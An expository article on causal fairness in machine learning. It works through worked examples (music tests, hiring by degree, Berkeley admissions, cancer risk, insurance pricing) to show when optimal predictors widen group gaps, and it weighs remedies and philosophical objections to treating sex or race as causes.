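E[Ŷ | a] = E[ E[Ŷ | features, a] | a ]

= E[ E[Ŷ | features] | a ]

= E[ E[Ŷ | R] | a ]

= E[ E[Ŷ | R] ]

= E[Ŷ]

The first line averages the predictions within each combination of features and then over the combinations found in the group. The second line drops a from the inner average because the predictor computes Ŷ from the features, so group membership adds nothing once they are known. The third line holds because the chosen predictor depends only on R. The fourth holds because R is d-separated from A and so has the same distribution in every group. The last line averages over R, which gives every group the same average prediction. ATV(Ŷ) is therefore zero, and ITV equals −|ATV(Y)|,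 which cannot be positive.

The proof shows that one optimal predictor adds no gap, but other optimal predictors may add one. Suppose the label is a fair coin toss and the only feature is sex. Sex is not requisite, so the theorem rules out an incentive. Under zero-one loss, however, every predictor is right half the time, so one that predicts heads for all men and tails for all women is also optimal, even though its ITV is 1.

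To prove the "if" direction, Ashurst and colleagues have to build a model with an added gap for every graph that meets the condition. They cannot take these models from the standard results on d-separation, which allow the distribution of every variable to be chosen, because here the distribution of Ŷ has to follow from optimality. They therefore construct models for the different kinds of path between the feature W and the label, all using a loss that rewards the single most likely answer.

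If the path runs forward from W to the label, predictors exaggerate the gap that the hiring test measures. Suppose W always equals A, and the label is 1 with probability 0.51 when W is 1 and 0.49 when W is 0. The optimal predictor copies W, so the gap grows from 0.02 in the labels to 1 in the predictions.

If W and the label instead share a hidden cause S, the construction uses a feature that is informative about the label in only one group. S is 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and the label equals S. The feature is W = A × S, where A is 0 or 1. In the group with A = 1, W equals the label. In the group with A = 0, W is always 0, so the predictor gives everyone the more likely label, 1. The average label is 0.2 in both groups, but the average prediction is 0.2 when A = 1 and 1 when A = 0, so ITV is 0.8. Longer paths with more colliders need a more elaborate version, in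 which each feature gives only the product of two hidden variables and the predictor has to multiply all the features together.

In another case, A itself lies on the path between the feature and the label. The feature copies A, while the label copies A half of the time and is otherwise random. The label gap is 0.5 and the prediction gap is 1. The published proof gives the label gap as 0.75, but its own probabilities imply 0.5, so ITV is 0.5 instead of the printed 0.25. The error doesn't affect the theorem, which only requires a positive ITV.

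None of these models would have an added gap under squared error, because the feature shows which group a person belongs to and the predictor can adjust for group membership. In the model with the hidden cause, for example, the predictor would give everyone with W = 0 a score of 0.2, their average label. An added gap under squared error therefore requires features that leave the group partly uncertain.

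### The criterion for P-admissible losses

Theorem 13 makes this precise for P-admissible losses, such as squared error and cross-entropy. A graph is compatible with an incentive for an added gap under such a loss only if it meets the condition of Theorem 11 and two more:

- A is not among the features;
- A is d-connected to U given the features, so that it can still be informative about the label once they are known.

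To see why, suppose that one of the added conditions fails. Then

E[Ŷ | a] = E[ E[Y | features] | a ]

= E[ E[Y | features, a] | a ]

= E[Y | a]

The first line holds because the best prediction under a P-admissible loss is the expected label given the features. The second also conditions the inner average on a, which changes nothing if a is already one of the features or adds no information about the label beyond them. The last line averages over the features within the group. Each group's average prediction therefore equals its average label, so ITV is zero.

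The hiring test illustrates the theorem. Sex influences the result only through the degree, which is an input to the model, so sex adds no further information and minimizing squared error reproduces the gap in the labels. In the music example, however, the path from sex through the initial test and aptitude to the final test stays open.

The same algebra gives the size of the distortion. Call E[Y | features, A] − E[Y | features] the correction for a person, meaning the amount by which an optimal prediction would change if the model learned the person's group. Averaging within groups gives

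ATV(Ŷ) = ATV(Y) − (average correction for a₁ − average correction for a₀)

In the music example, the average correction is +0.02025 for women and −0.02025 for men. The model makes neither correction, which produces the gap of 0.0405.

### Value of information

Decision analysts call the last condition value of information. A variable has it if a decision-maker could achieve a higher expected utility by learning the variable before deciding. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows a variable to have value of information exactly when the variable would be requisite if added to the inputs. Theorem 13 therefore implies that a P-admissible loss can give an incentive for an added gap only where the graph allows the predictor to do better by knowing A. Ashurst and colleagues describe the cause as an inability to separate a feature's information about A from its information about Y. In the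 music example, failing the initial test is weaker evidence of low aptitude for women than for men, but failing is also evidence of being a woman, and the model receives the two kinds of evidence only in combination.

Value of information does not always indicate unfairness, as the university that predicts grades from gender and high school shows. Race affects grades only through the school, so race has no value of information once the school is known. Under squared error, the predictions then reproduce the racial gap in grades without widening it, although they respond to race through the school. If the university removes the school from the inputs, race becomes useful to know and so meets the added conditions of Theorem 13. But the only remaining feature is gender, which is unrelated to both race and grades, so the condition of Theorem 11 fails. An optimal predictor then gives everyone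 the same score, and the gap in the predictions disappears.

A graph that allows value of information does not guarantee it either, because a variable can change the probabilities without changing the best decision. This is why Everitt and colleagues also had to construct models for their proof. Under zero-one loss, for example, knowing a music student's sex has no value. The chance of passing the final test stays above one half for everyone who passed the initial test and below one half for everyone who failed it, so the predictions do not change, and accuracy stays at 90.5% and ITV at 0.05. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the graphical test to several decisions in a row, where one may have to remove a useless input before the test shows that another is useless.

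### Supplying the protected variable

Theorem 13 requires A to be absent from the features, so supplying A removes the incentive for an added gap under any P-admissible loss, whatever the rest of the graph looks like (Corollary 14). Under squared error, this is because an optimal predictor with A as an input cannot be too low on average for one group. If it were, raising all of that group's predictions by the same amount would reduce the loss.

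The predictions for the music students, recomputed from the probabilities in the example, are:

| Initial test | Sex | Zero-one loss | Squared error | Squared error, sex supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Man | 0 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Fail | Woman | 0 | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Pass | Man | 1 | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Pass | Woman | 1 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| ITV | | 0.05 | 0.0405 | 0 |

Two entries differ from those Ashurst and colleagues printed. For a model that is given sex as an input, they print 0.01 for a man who failed, but every such man has low aptitude and so has a 5% chance of passing the final test. For a model that is not given sex, one version of their table also shows a lower score for women who passed than for men who passed, which is impossible because the model has the same input for both. Their ITV figures are correct to two decimal places.

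Adding sex as an input removes the entire gap but improves the predictions only slightly, reducing the average squared error by about 1%, from 0.0860 to 0.0851. A developer who judged features only by how much they improve accuracy might well leave it out.

Scores rise from about 0.10 to 0.14 for women who failed the initial test, but fall from 0.905 to 0.903 for women who passed it. Ashurst and colleagues note that talented women who passed may find this unfair, since they overcame a biased test and then lost points for being women. Men who failed lose the most, dropping from 0.095 to 0.05, although 0.05 is their true chance.

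The example also shows that an average gap of zero implies little about people of equal ability. Without sex as a feature, the average prediction is 0.905 for high-aptitude men and 0.824 for high-aptitude women, because a tenth of these women failed the initial test. With sex included, the averages are 0.907 and 0.826, so high-aptitude women are still 0.081 behind. The overall gap closes because low-aptitude women now receive 0.174 on average and low-aptitude men 0.093, where both previously received 0.136. The model cannot distinguish the high-aptitude women who failed from the other women who failed, so it raises the prediction for all of them, and most of the increase goes to women with low aptitude.

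In the version by Chiappa and Isaac, giving the model each student's sex corrects every prediction. The initial score is X = αA + βM, where A is sex and M is aptitude, and the final score is Y = γM. In an example with α = β = γ = 1, A is 1 for men and −1 for women, in equal numbers, and M is independent of sex, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear prediction from X alone is X/2 = (A + M)/2, which averages 1 point higher for men although the final scores have no gap. If the model also receives A, it can compute X − A = M, which is each student's exact final score. The bias shifts every score in a group by the same known amount, so the model can subtract it. In the pass-or-fail version, the biased test loses information about individual women that knowing their sex cannot restore.

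ITV can also be zero when influences in the predictions cancel. Sex has no effect on the labels along any causal path. When the predictor is given sex, being a woman raises the average score by 3.8 points if initial results are held at the men's pass rate, and women's lower pass rate on the initial test lowers it by the same amount. Plecko and Bareinboim's result that an optimal score matches the label along each type of causal path does not apply here, because aptitude is a hidden common cause of both tests.

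### Uneven records in medicine

A similar problem occurs in medicine when doctors record a risk factor less reliably for some patients than for others. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied predictions of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%), although slightly more of them developed it within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by about 74% among white participants and had no detectable effect among black participants. This would be expected if many black participants with affected relatives did not know their family history or were not asked about it.

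An algorithm that did not have race as an input gave family history the same weight for everyone. It underestimated risk for black participants and overestimated it for white participants. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the weight of family history depend on it, the predictions matched the actual rates in both groups better. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more black patients would have qualified for screening. As in the music example, overall accuracy improved only slightly.

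The parallel is not exact, because some of the change in the high-risk group reflects a general difference in risk that the algorithm had no other way to detect. Among people without a reported family history, black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer, a difference Zink and colleagues attribute to several causes, including unequal access to care. They also warn that adding race may not improve predictions if the algorithm learns from biased labels. Corollary 14 does not protect against biased labels either, because a predictor that reproduces each group's average label also reproduces any error in that average.

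### What a graph can rule out

The conditions in Theorem 13 are necessary but not sufficient. A graph can meet all of them even when the missing variable narrows the gap, as in an example from *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019). Khani and Liang study features that contain random error, such as an exam score that measures a student's knowledge imprecisely. The error has the same distribution for everyone, so the exam isn't biased towards anyone.

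In the example, two thirds of the people belong to a group with an average knowledge of 1, and the rest to a group with an average of 4. The label is knowledge itself. Because the scores are noisy, the best straight-line prediction pulls everyone towards the overall average of 2:

Ŷ = 6/11 + (8/11) × score

The average prediction is 1.27 for the first group and 3.45 for the second, so a label gap of 3 becomes a prediction gap of 2.18, and ITV is −0.82. A curved prediction would also narrow the gap, but by a different amount. The graph satisfies every condition of Theorem 13, since the score depends on the group through knowledge and the group remains informative once the score is known. Whether a missing variable widens or narrows a gap depends on the direction of the corrections the model fails to make. In the music example, those corrections would have closed a gap created by the biased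 test, whereas here they would have restored the gap in the labels.

These predictions narrow the gap but are still harmful, because they underestimate the stronger group by 0.55 on average and overestimate the weaker one by 0.27. If the model also uses group membership as an input, these average errors disappear, but two people from different groups with the same exam score then receive predictions 1.8 points apart. Khani and Liang prove that this trade-off holds generally in linear regression with noisy features when the groups' averages differ. When they added noise to three real datasets, the difference in errors between groups increased in the data on school grades and on crime rates, where the groups had different distributions, but not in the data on law students, where the distributions were similar.

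Ashurst and colleagues simulated random models on graphs that meet the condition of Theorem 11, and 20% had an ITV above 0.01 under zero-one loss. They also generated 1,000 models that meet the conditions of Theorem 13, and 16% of these had an ITV above 0.01 under a P-admissible loss. Changing the number of variables or the density of arrows made little difference. The conditions of Theorem 13 are stricter, so fewer graphs meet them, but among those that do, choosing a P-admissible loss does not make added gaps rare. Still, about five in six of these models had no added gap above 0.01, so meeting the conditions is weak evidence of a problem.

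A graph can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot confirm one, and it does not show how large the gap would be, which requires data on the features, labels and groups. But an outside auditor can use a graph without access to a company's model. For example, someone who knows that ability influences both a test score and job performance can draw those arrows without measuring ability.

However, ruling out an incentive is safe only if the graph is correct. If the music school believed its initial test was unbiased, it would leave out the arrow from sex to the test. The initial result would then be d-separated from sex, and the school would wrongly conclude from Theorem 11 that there is no added gap. Data on the initial results could expose this mistake, since 52.5% of men pass but only 47.5% of women. The proofs that rule out a gap need only statistical independence, so where such data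 exist, one can test their assumptions directly instead of relying on the graph. Even with a correct graph, the results cover only optimal predictors, so supplying A may not prevent an added gap if the model cannot learn how the meaning of the other features depends on A.

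## How a harmless feature comes to carry a forbidden influence

The example of the company that hired by doctorate shows that ITV can miss a change in how a gap arises. A predictor may narrow the gap between men and women while penalising people for something the labels treat as irrelevant, such as their choice of degree. To detect this, we need to compare predictions with labels along chosen causal paths.

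### Path-specific effects

The standard illustration is a 1975 study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) recounts that the university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. But within departments, women did about as well as men or slightly better. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments with many applicants per place. The original analysis treated a direct effect of sex on admission as unfair and an effect through the choice of department as fair.

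Some made-up numbers for two departments reproduce these totals:

| | Apply to department 1 | Accepted by department 1 | Accepted by department 2 | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 60% | 20% | 44% |
| Women | 30% | 63% | 23% | 35% |

If applicants chose departments as men do but the departments treated them as women, the acceptance rate would be 0.6 × 63% + 0.4 × 23% = 47%. The direct effect of being a woman is therefore +3 points relative to the men's rate. If applicants chose as women do but the departments treated them as men, the rate would be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%, so the effect through the choice of department is −12 points. The two effects add up to the observed gap of −9 points, but they would not if being a woman made more difference in one department than in the other.

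In general, choose a baseline group a₀, a comparison group a₁ and a set of causal paths P. Change A from a₀ to a₁, but let only the arrows in P transmit the change. An input that arrives along any other arrow keeps the value it would have had under a₀, with the same noise terms. The path-specific effect (PSE) on a variable V is then

PSE(V) = E[V, with the change carried along P only] − E[V under a₀]

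Ashurst and colleagues compare this effect on the prediction with the same effect on the label. They call the difference in size the path-specific introduced effect (PSIE):

PSIE = |PSE(Ŷ)| − |PSE(Y)|

### Penalising a degree that women choose

Their main example is a company that trains a model to score job applications as its human reviewers do. Applicants have a degree in either maths or statistics. The reviewers consider the degrees equally valuable and give each a score of 5, but they then add 1 point for men and subtract 1 point for women. Half of the applicants are women. Of the men, 80% studied maths, and of the women, 80% studied statistics. The model receives only the degree and trains with squared error, so it learns the average score for each degree:

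maths: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6

statistics: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4

The model therefore marks statisticians down by 1.2 points, although no reviewer thinks less of statistics. It does so because a degree in statistics suggests that the applicant is a woman, and the reviewers mark women down. A man with this degree also gets 4.4, where the reviewers would have given him 6. An auditor could easily overlook the problem, since the model's only input is a criterion most people would accept.

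Calculating the PSIE through the degree means taking men as the baseline and giving them the degrees they would have had as women, with everything else unchanged. The reviewers' average stays at 6, so the effect on the label is zero. The average prediction falls from 0.8 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 4.4 = 5.36 to 0.2 × 5.6 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 4.64. The PSIE is therefore 0.72.

ITV, by contrast, makes the model look like an improvement on the labels. The label gap is 6 − 4 = 2 and the prediction gap is 0.72, so ITV is −1.28. The model did narrow the gap, but it replaced the reviewers' direct effect of sex on the score with a smaller effect that runs entirely through the degree. Because ITV subtracts the total label gap from the total prediction gap, the loss of the larger direct effect hides the new one.

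The more closely the degree tracks sex, the more of the reviewers' bias returns through it. If we code men and maths as 1, and women and statistics as −1, the correlation r between sex and degree is 0.6. The model predicts a score of 5 + rD for someone with degree D. D averages r for men and −r for women, so the average predictions for men and women differ by 2r², while their average labels differ by 2. A correlation of 0.6 therefore brings back 36% of the gap in the labels, and a correlation of 0.9 would bring back 81%.

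### The same penalty with acceptable labels

The reviewers in this example are biased, but the penalty does not depend on their bias. Ashurst and colleagues change the example so that sex affects the scores through coding experience instead of directly. The job requires coding experience, and more of the men have it. Many people would call these scores fair.

For example, suppose that 80% of the men and 20% of the women have coding experience, and that within each sex experience is unrelated to the degree. The reviewers start from 5, add 1 point for experience and subtract 1 point for no experience, so men score 5.6 on average and women 4.4. Since most mathematicians are men, 68% of mathematicians have coding experience, compared with 32% of statisticians. A model that receives only the degree therefore gives mathematicians 5.36 and statisticians 4.64. The degree has no effect on the reviewers'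 scores, but it does affect the model's predictions, which differ by 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.432 on average between men and women. This difference is the PSIE through the degree, and it arises even though every label is acceptable.

Supplying coding experience as a feature removes the penalty. The model can then give 6 to everyone with experience and 4 to everyone without it, which matches every label, so the degree adds no information and the PSIE through it falls to zero. But the gap between men and women rises from 0.432 to 1.2, because the model now reproduces the whole difference in coding experience. Someone who judged the two models by the size of the gap would choose the one that penalises statisticians, even though many of them have coding experience.

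The fix also requires accurate records. If the company records coding experience wrongly for 10% of applicants, the degree helps the model guess which records are wrong. Among people with experience on record, the best prediction is 5.90 for a mathematician and 5.62 for a statistician, so statisticians still face a penalty of 0.28. Giving the model each applicant's sex instead of their coding experience would also make the degree uninformative, but the model would then predict 5.6 for every man and 4.4 for every woman, and the labels contain no such direct effect of sex.

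### What the graph shows

By Theorem 17, a graph is compatible with a model in which every optimal predictor has a positive PSIE along P if and only if P contains a directed path from A to a requisite feature and on to the prediction. In the coding example, the degree is requisite because of the route degree ← sex → coding experience → score. That route is blocked once the predictor receives coding experience as an input. If the graph also has no arrow from degree to score, the degree is no longer requisite, and the theorem rules out an incentive for a PSIE through it.

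The condition is necessary because some optimal predictor uses only requisite features. If no path in P leads from A to a requisite feature, a change in A along P cannot affect this predictor, so PSE(Ŷ) is zero. PSIE can never exceed the size of PSE(Ŷ), so it cannot be positive. To prove that the condition is also sufficient, Ashurst and colleagues reuse the models from the proof of Theorem 11, the corresponding result for ITV.

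Theorem 17 requires arrows that lead forward from A, while Theorem 11 allows any open path. Suppose that the region where people grow up influences both their religion and the school they attend, and that an employer predicts performance from the school. Predictions may then differ more between religions than performance does. But religion doesn't affect which school people attend, so it causes no part of this gap, and PSIE is zero.

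It is less clear what a P-admissible loss, such as squared error, can rule out. If P contains paths to the prediction and none to the label, the condition is the same as in Theorem 17, because PSIE is then the size of the effect on the prediction. Ashurst and colleagues leave open whether other choices of P give a stricter condition. The degree example shows that squared error alone is not enough.

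Supplying the protected variable is not always enough either. In the music course, doing so brings ITV to zero, but only because influences cancel, and the PSIE through the biased initial test rises slightly, from 0.041 to 0.043.

### Proxies, responses and counterfactual fairness

PSIE resembles some earlier concepts that answer different questions. Kilbertus and colleagues ask whether a proxy, such as a person's first name, affects the prediction. Formally, a predictor shows proxy discrimination if its distribution of predictions changes when one intervenes on the proxy:

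P(Ŷ | do(proxy = p)) ≠ P(Ŷ | do(proxy = p′)) for some values p and p′

This definition suits someone who accepts every causal path from sex to the prediction except those through a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues also define a stricter standard, which allows only paths through a "resolving variable", one that sex influences in an acceptable way. Under either standard, someone must first classify each variable. In the degree example, the company would probably classify the degree as resolving and find nothing wrong. Ashurst and colleagues suggest using PSIE to inform this classification, because an amplified effect through the degree is a reason to treat it as a proxy.

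A response incentive on the protected variable A means that the output of every optimal predictor depends on A. Everitt and colleagues proved that this makes every optimal predictor counterfactually unfair. Even a small effect counts, because the definition requires only that some intervention on A would change the output for some values of the noise.

These concepts and PSIE give different results for a second company. Suppose it has the same applicants as the first, but its reviewers ignore sex and think that a maths degree deserves 5.6 and a statistics degree 4.4. The optimal model is identical to the first company's, but here it gives weight to the degree because the reviewers value the degree itself.

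| | Reviewers value both degrees equally and favour men | Reviewers value maths more and ignore sex |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in labels | 2 | 0.72 |
| Gap in predictions | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| ITV | −1.28 | 0 |
| PSIE through the degree | 0.72 | 0 |
| Proxy discrimination, if the degree counts as a proxy | Yes | Yes |
| Response incentive for sex | Yes | Yes |

Proxy discrimination and response incentives depend only on how the model uses its inputs, so they cannot distinguish between the companies. PSIE can, because it includes the effect on the labels. The measures also disagree about the university that predicts grades from applicants' high schools, where race has a response incentive but the PSIE through the school is zero under squared error.

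If every optimal predictor has a positive PSIE, then every optimal predictor responds to A. The converse is false, as in the university example. We cannot detect this difference from a graph alone, because the test for a response incentive, which Carey and colleagues published in an early form, also checks for a directed path from A to a requisite feature. When P contains every causal path from A, this test is the same as the one in Theorem 17.

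A low PSIE doesn't guarantee fairness either. If the reviewers marked down statistics because they associated it with women, the model would only reproduce their penalty, and the PSIE would again be zero. Someone would still have to judge whether the effect in the labels was acceptable.

### Estimating the effects

Unlike ITV, a PSIE usually requires the causal graph and sometimes, as Ashurst and colleagues point out, the exact functions in the model. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) similarly notes that one can assess proxy discrimination only with a valid graph.

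An auditor with access to the company's model can measure the degree's effect on the prediction by entering the same application with each degree, which changes the output by 1.2 points. The degree's effect on the label is harder to measure because the auditor cannot have the reviewers score the applications again. Without records of sex, the auditor might compare the reviewers' average scores for the two degrees. These are 5.6 and 4.4, the same as the model's outputs, because training with squared error fits the model to those averages. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the model had added nothing. With records of sex, the auditor could compare men with men and find that the reviewers gave them 6 whatever their degree.

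Such comparisons can fail if an unrecorded variable influences both the feature and the label. At Berkeley, nobody recorded the applicants' aptitude. Suppose aptitude affects both the choice of department and the chance of acceptance. Department choice is then a collider, so comparing men and women within a department can mislead. If only the ablest women apply to a competitive department, equal acceptance rates there could conceal discrimination against them.

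Sometimes no amount of data on the recorded variables is enough to estimate the effect along a particular path. Suppose that sex influences career objectives, which affect admission both directly and through the choice of department. To estimate the effect that runs from sex through objectives and then department, one would have to know both the objectives each man has and those he would have had as a woman, but the data can show only one of the two. In 2005, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl worked out exactly which path-specific effects can be estimated when the noise terms are independent. Effects defined in other ways are easier to estimate, but the definitions are less general.

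A similar difficulty affects attempts to remove a proxy's influence. Kilbertus and colleagues consider a feature X that depends on the proxy P and on the protected variable:

X = βP + αA + noise

A predictor based on X − βP is free of the influence of the proxy P, though it needs P as an input. But regressing X on P would generally give the wrong β, because A influences both and the regression would attribute part of A's effect to P.

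### Can sex or race be a cause?

All of this assumes that one can change a person's sex or race, at least in thought, and trace the consequences. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to this on theoretical grounds. She defends a constructivist view of race, on which racial categories are the product of historical practices such as slavery and segregation. On this view, belonging to a racial category affects what a person's other characteristics mean to people, so two people cannot be identical in everything except race. She sets aside the usual objection, that no experimenter can change an applicant's race, because researchers can work around it, for instance by sending employers identical applications under different names. She adds that "discrimination" both describes and condemns an act, so identifying it takes a moral theory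 as well as an account of what the categories consist of.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann direct the objection at causal graphs, which assume modularity: one can change any one mechanism without changing the others. Their analogy is a graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". By modularity, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue and "Catholic" would still have the same meaning and the same other effects. That is implausible because attending Mass is part of being Catholic, not an effect of it. They argue that the same holds for sex and department choice, because the view of maths as a male field is part of what sex means as a social category. If so, the distinction between a direct effect of sex and an effect through department choice has no sound basis.

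They also argue that the social pattern makes discrimination a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and perhaps unkind. The act would resemble sex discrimination only if society treated people with such earlobes differently in many areas of life. A model that isolates sex from those patterns would therefore remove the reason for objecting to the effect of sex.

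Path-specific effects may not answer this, even though they include what happens through schools, jobs and neighbourhoods. As Phenomenal World (2019) points out, the method still switches race between white and black at the top of a graph and follows the consequences down. In the degree example, the PSIE depends on which degrees men would have had as women. If women's preference for statistics is part of what it means to be a woman in that society, there may be no definite answer.

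Defenders of causal models have tried to replace race with something easier to change. Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed studying the effect of a decision-maker's perception of race. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that this cannot cover indirect paths, because an employer's perception of a candidate does not explain why the candidate has her qualifications. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) also challenge redefining the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. The proposal would not help with the degree example either, because the model never perceives anyone's sex.

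Weinberger proposes manipulating signals of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this in an experiment that sent employers fictional applications, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more calls than those with black-sounding names. The result is evidence of racial discrimination because names signal race to employers, and we can accept this without settling what race is. But Weinberger mostly restricts the analysis to cases in which somebody detects a person's race, and regards indirect proxies, which include the degree, as a harder problem.

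*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) keeps race as a cause but puts it in a separate, more abstract model. The paper compares race to colour. Suppose a bird pecks at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson object. One can say that it pecked because the object was red or because it was crimson, but "red" and "crimson" should not be separate causes in one graph. Similarly, a person's race may consist of many lower-level attributes, such as ancestry, appearance and social position. Changing race means changing some of these attributes, and the abstract model is valid if every such change has the same effect on the outcome as the corresponding change of race.

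This answers the argument from modularity but creates a problem for path-specific effects, because the modeller has to state which attributes make up the category, and people will disagree about that. The calculation of the PSIE through the degree is still valid if the degree is not one of the attributes that make up sex as a social category. If it is one of them, it cannot also appear in the same graph as an effect of sex, so the PSIE through it is undefined.

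Much of the degree example still holds even if the critics are right. The degree on an application can be changed without changing anyone's sex, and doing so shifts the model's score by 1.2 points but does not change the reviewers' score. The share of applicants with the degree also differs between the sexes by 60 percentage points. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.72 again, which now describes the degree's effect combined with its statistical association with sex. The test for proxy discrimination likewise requires intervening only on the proxy. Theorem 17, response incentives and counterfactual fairness have no such substitute, because their definitions require interventions on A.

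The objection does not affect the results on ITV, separation and sufficiency, because they concern statistical dependence. Ashurst and colleagues note that one could restate them using Bayesian networks, graphs that need not represent causal relationships. Supplying the protected variable still removes the incentive for a positive ITV under a P-admissible loss, even if that variable causes nothing. These results still require sorting people into groups, which Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge is difficult practically and ethically.

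## What happens when the protected variable is hidden, supplied or averaged out

Developers often try to prevent discrimination by leaving the protected variable A out of a model's inputs, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. This approach fails in both the degree example, where the model marks down statisticians, and the music example, where the model favours men.

The alternatives to hiding the protected variable, A, all use it in some way. Developers can supply A to the model as a feature. They can train with A and then average it out, so that the finished predictor does not require it as an input. Or they can constrain the model so that A has no effect on the prediction along causal paths they judge unfair.

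### Four remedies on two examples

The labels are biased in the degree example, where the reviewers give every man 6 and every woman 4. In the music example, the labels are fair, but the initial test, which is used as a feature, is biased against women. The table shows the optimal predictions under squared error. Ashurst and colleagues worked out what happens when sex is hidden in both examples and when it is supplied in the music example. The other entries and the comparison of remedies are new calculations from their published examples.

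| Remedy | Degree example: predictions | Gap | Music example: predictions after failing and passing the initial test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide sex | Maths 5.6, statistics 4.4 | 0.72 | 0.095 and 0.905 | 0.0405 |
| Supply sex | Men 6, women 4 | 2 | Men 0.050 and 0.907, women 0.136 and 0.903 | 0 |
| Train with sex, then average | 5 for everyone | 0 | 0.093 and 0.905 | 0.0406 |
| Forbid effects along unfair paths | Maths 5.6, statistics 4.4 | 0.72 | 0.5 for everyone | 0 |

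Each gap is the men's average prediction minus the women's. In the last row, the model is not allowed to respond to sex directly in either example. In the music example, it is also not allowed to transmit any effect of sex through the biased initial test.

To see why averaging works in one example and fails in the other, write x for the other features and μ(x, a) for the average label among people in group a with those features. This is the optimal prediction when A is supplied. Hiding A and averaging it out both combine these predictions, but with different weights:

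hidden: Ŷ(x) = Σ μ(x, a) × P(a | x), summed over the groups

averaged: Ŷ(x) = Σ μ(x, a) × P(a), summed over the groups

When A is hidden, the predictor weights each group by its share among people with the same features, so the features serve as evidence of group membership. Averaging over A instead weights each group by its share of the whole population, which is the same for every x.

In the degree example, μ is 6 for men and 4 for women, whatever their degree. The model without sex as an input gives mathematicians 5.6 only because 80% of them are men. Weighting by the population shares of men and women instead gives both degrees 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, which is the value the reviewers place on each degree.

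In the music example, averaging gives 0.093 to everyone who failed the initial test and 0.905 to everyone who passed. These are almost the same predictions as before. Since 52.5% of men pass the initial test and only 47.5% of women do, the gap is

0.05 × (0.905 − 0.093) = 0.0406

Averaging stops the model from using a failed test as evidence that a student is a woman. But the music gap arises because the test fails too many women, and the model can correct for this only if it is given each student's gender.

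Supplying sex to the model closes the gap in the music example, but in the degree example the model learns to give men 6 and women 4, as the reviewers do. ITV is zero in both examples, even though the degree labels are biased.

The right remedy therefore depends on where A introduced the bias. If A distorted a feature and the labels are sound, as with the unevenly recorded family histories in the cancer study, supplying A helps. If A distorted the labels, averaging A out is better.

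Averaging can also remove differences that people accept. In the version where the reviewers reward coding experience instead of favouring men, a model that sees only degree and sex predicts 5.6 for men and 4.4 for women. Averaging would again give everyone 5, so statisticians would no longer face a penalty, but applicants with coding experience would get no credit for it.

### When the feature and the label are both biased

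The linear version of the music course shows what happens if sex distorts both tests. As before, M is aptitude, with a mean of 0 for both sexes, and A is 1 for men and −1 for women. The initial score X and the final score Y are now

X = M + αA

Y = M + δA

so α is the bias in the feature and δ the bias in the label. A model that receives both X and A can work out that M = X − αA, and it predicts

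Ŷ = X + (δ − α)A = M + δA

It has removed the bias in the feature but kept the bias in the label. If the developers then average over A, the term (δ − α)A disappears, leaving

Ŷ = X = M + αA

The prediction no longer has the bias in the label, but it now has the bias in the feature. The gap between men and women is 2δ if sex is supplied and 2α if it is averaged out. If both tests are biased, neither remedy recovers M.

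When the two biases are equal, the coefficient δ − α is zero, so knowing sex doesn't improve the prediction. Hiding sex, supplying it and averaging it out then all produce the same biased scores. An auditor who found that adding sex made no difference might wrongly conclude that neither test was biased.

Recovering M requires knowing α. If men and women have the same average aptitude, the gap of 2α in the initial scores must be bias, and the model can subtract it. But we cannot confirm this assumption from the scores, because a real difference in aptitude could produce the same gap.

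### Averaging in economics and insurance

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a method for models used to set prices or determine eligibility. Such models are often barred from using race or sex but allowed to use correlated variables such as postcodes and credit scores. The method removes the proxy effects of these variables while preserving accuracy that an outright ban on them would lose.

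Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, developed essentially the same procedure, gave it a probabilistic justification and dealt with its effect on an insurer's total income. They illustrated it with invented health insurance data in which women make more claims than men and are more likely to smoke. Women hold 45% of all policies but 85% of smokers' policies.

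If the insurer ignores sex, it expects 0.229 claims from each smoker and 0.176 from each non-smoker. Averaging over the population shares of men and women changes these to 0.200 and 0.184. The extra charge for smoking falls from 0.053 to 0.016 claims, so about 70% of the original extra charge arose because most smokers in the data were women. If smokers were mostly men, men's lower claims would partly offset the effect of smoking, and averaging would raise the charge instead.

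The claims in this example are accurate records, unlike the reviewers' scores. Insurers might still average out sex because EU law requires gender-neutral premiums. Men then subsidize women, who cause 53.6% of the costs in the example but pay 47.8% when the insurer ignores sex and 45.7% when it averages out sex. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that such subsidies may have unwanted effects, for instance on who chooses to buy insurance.

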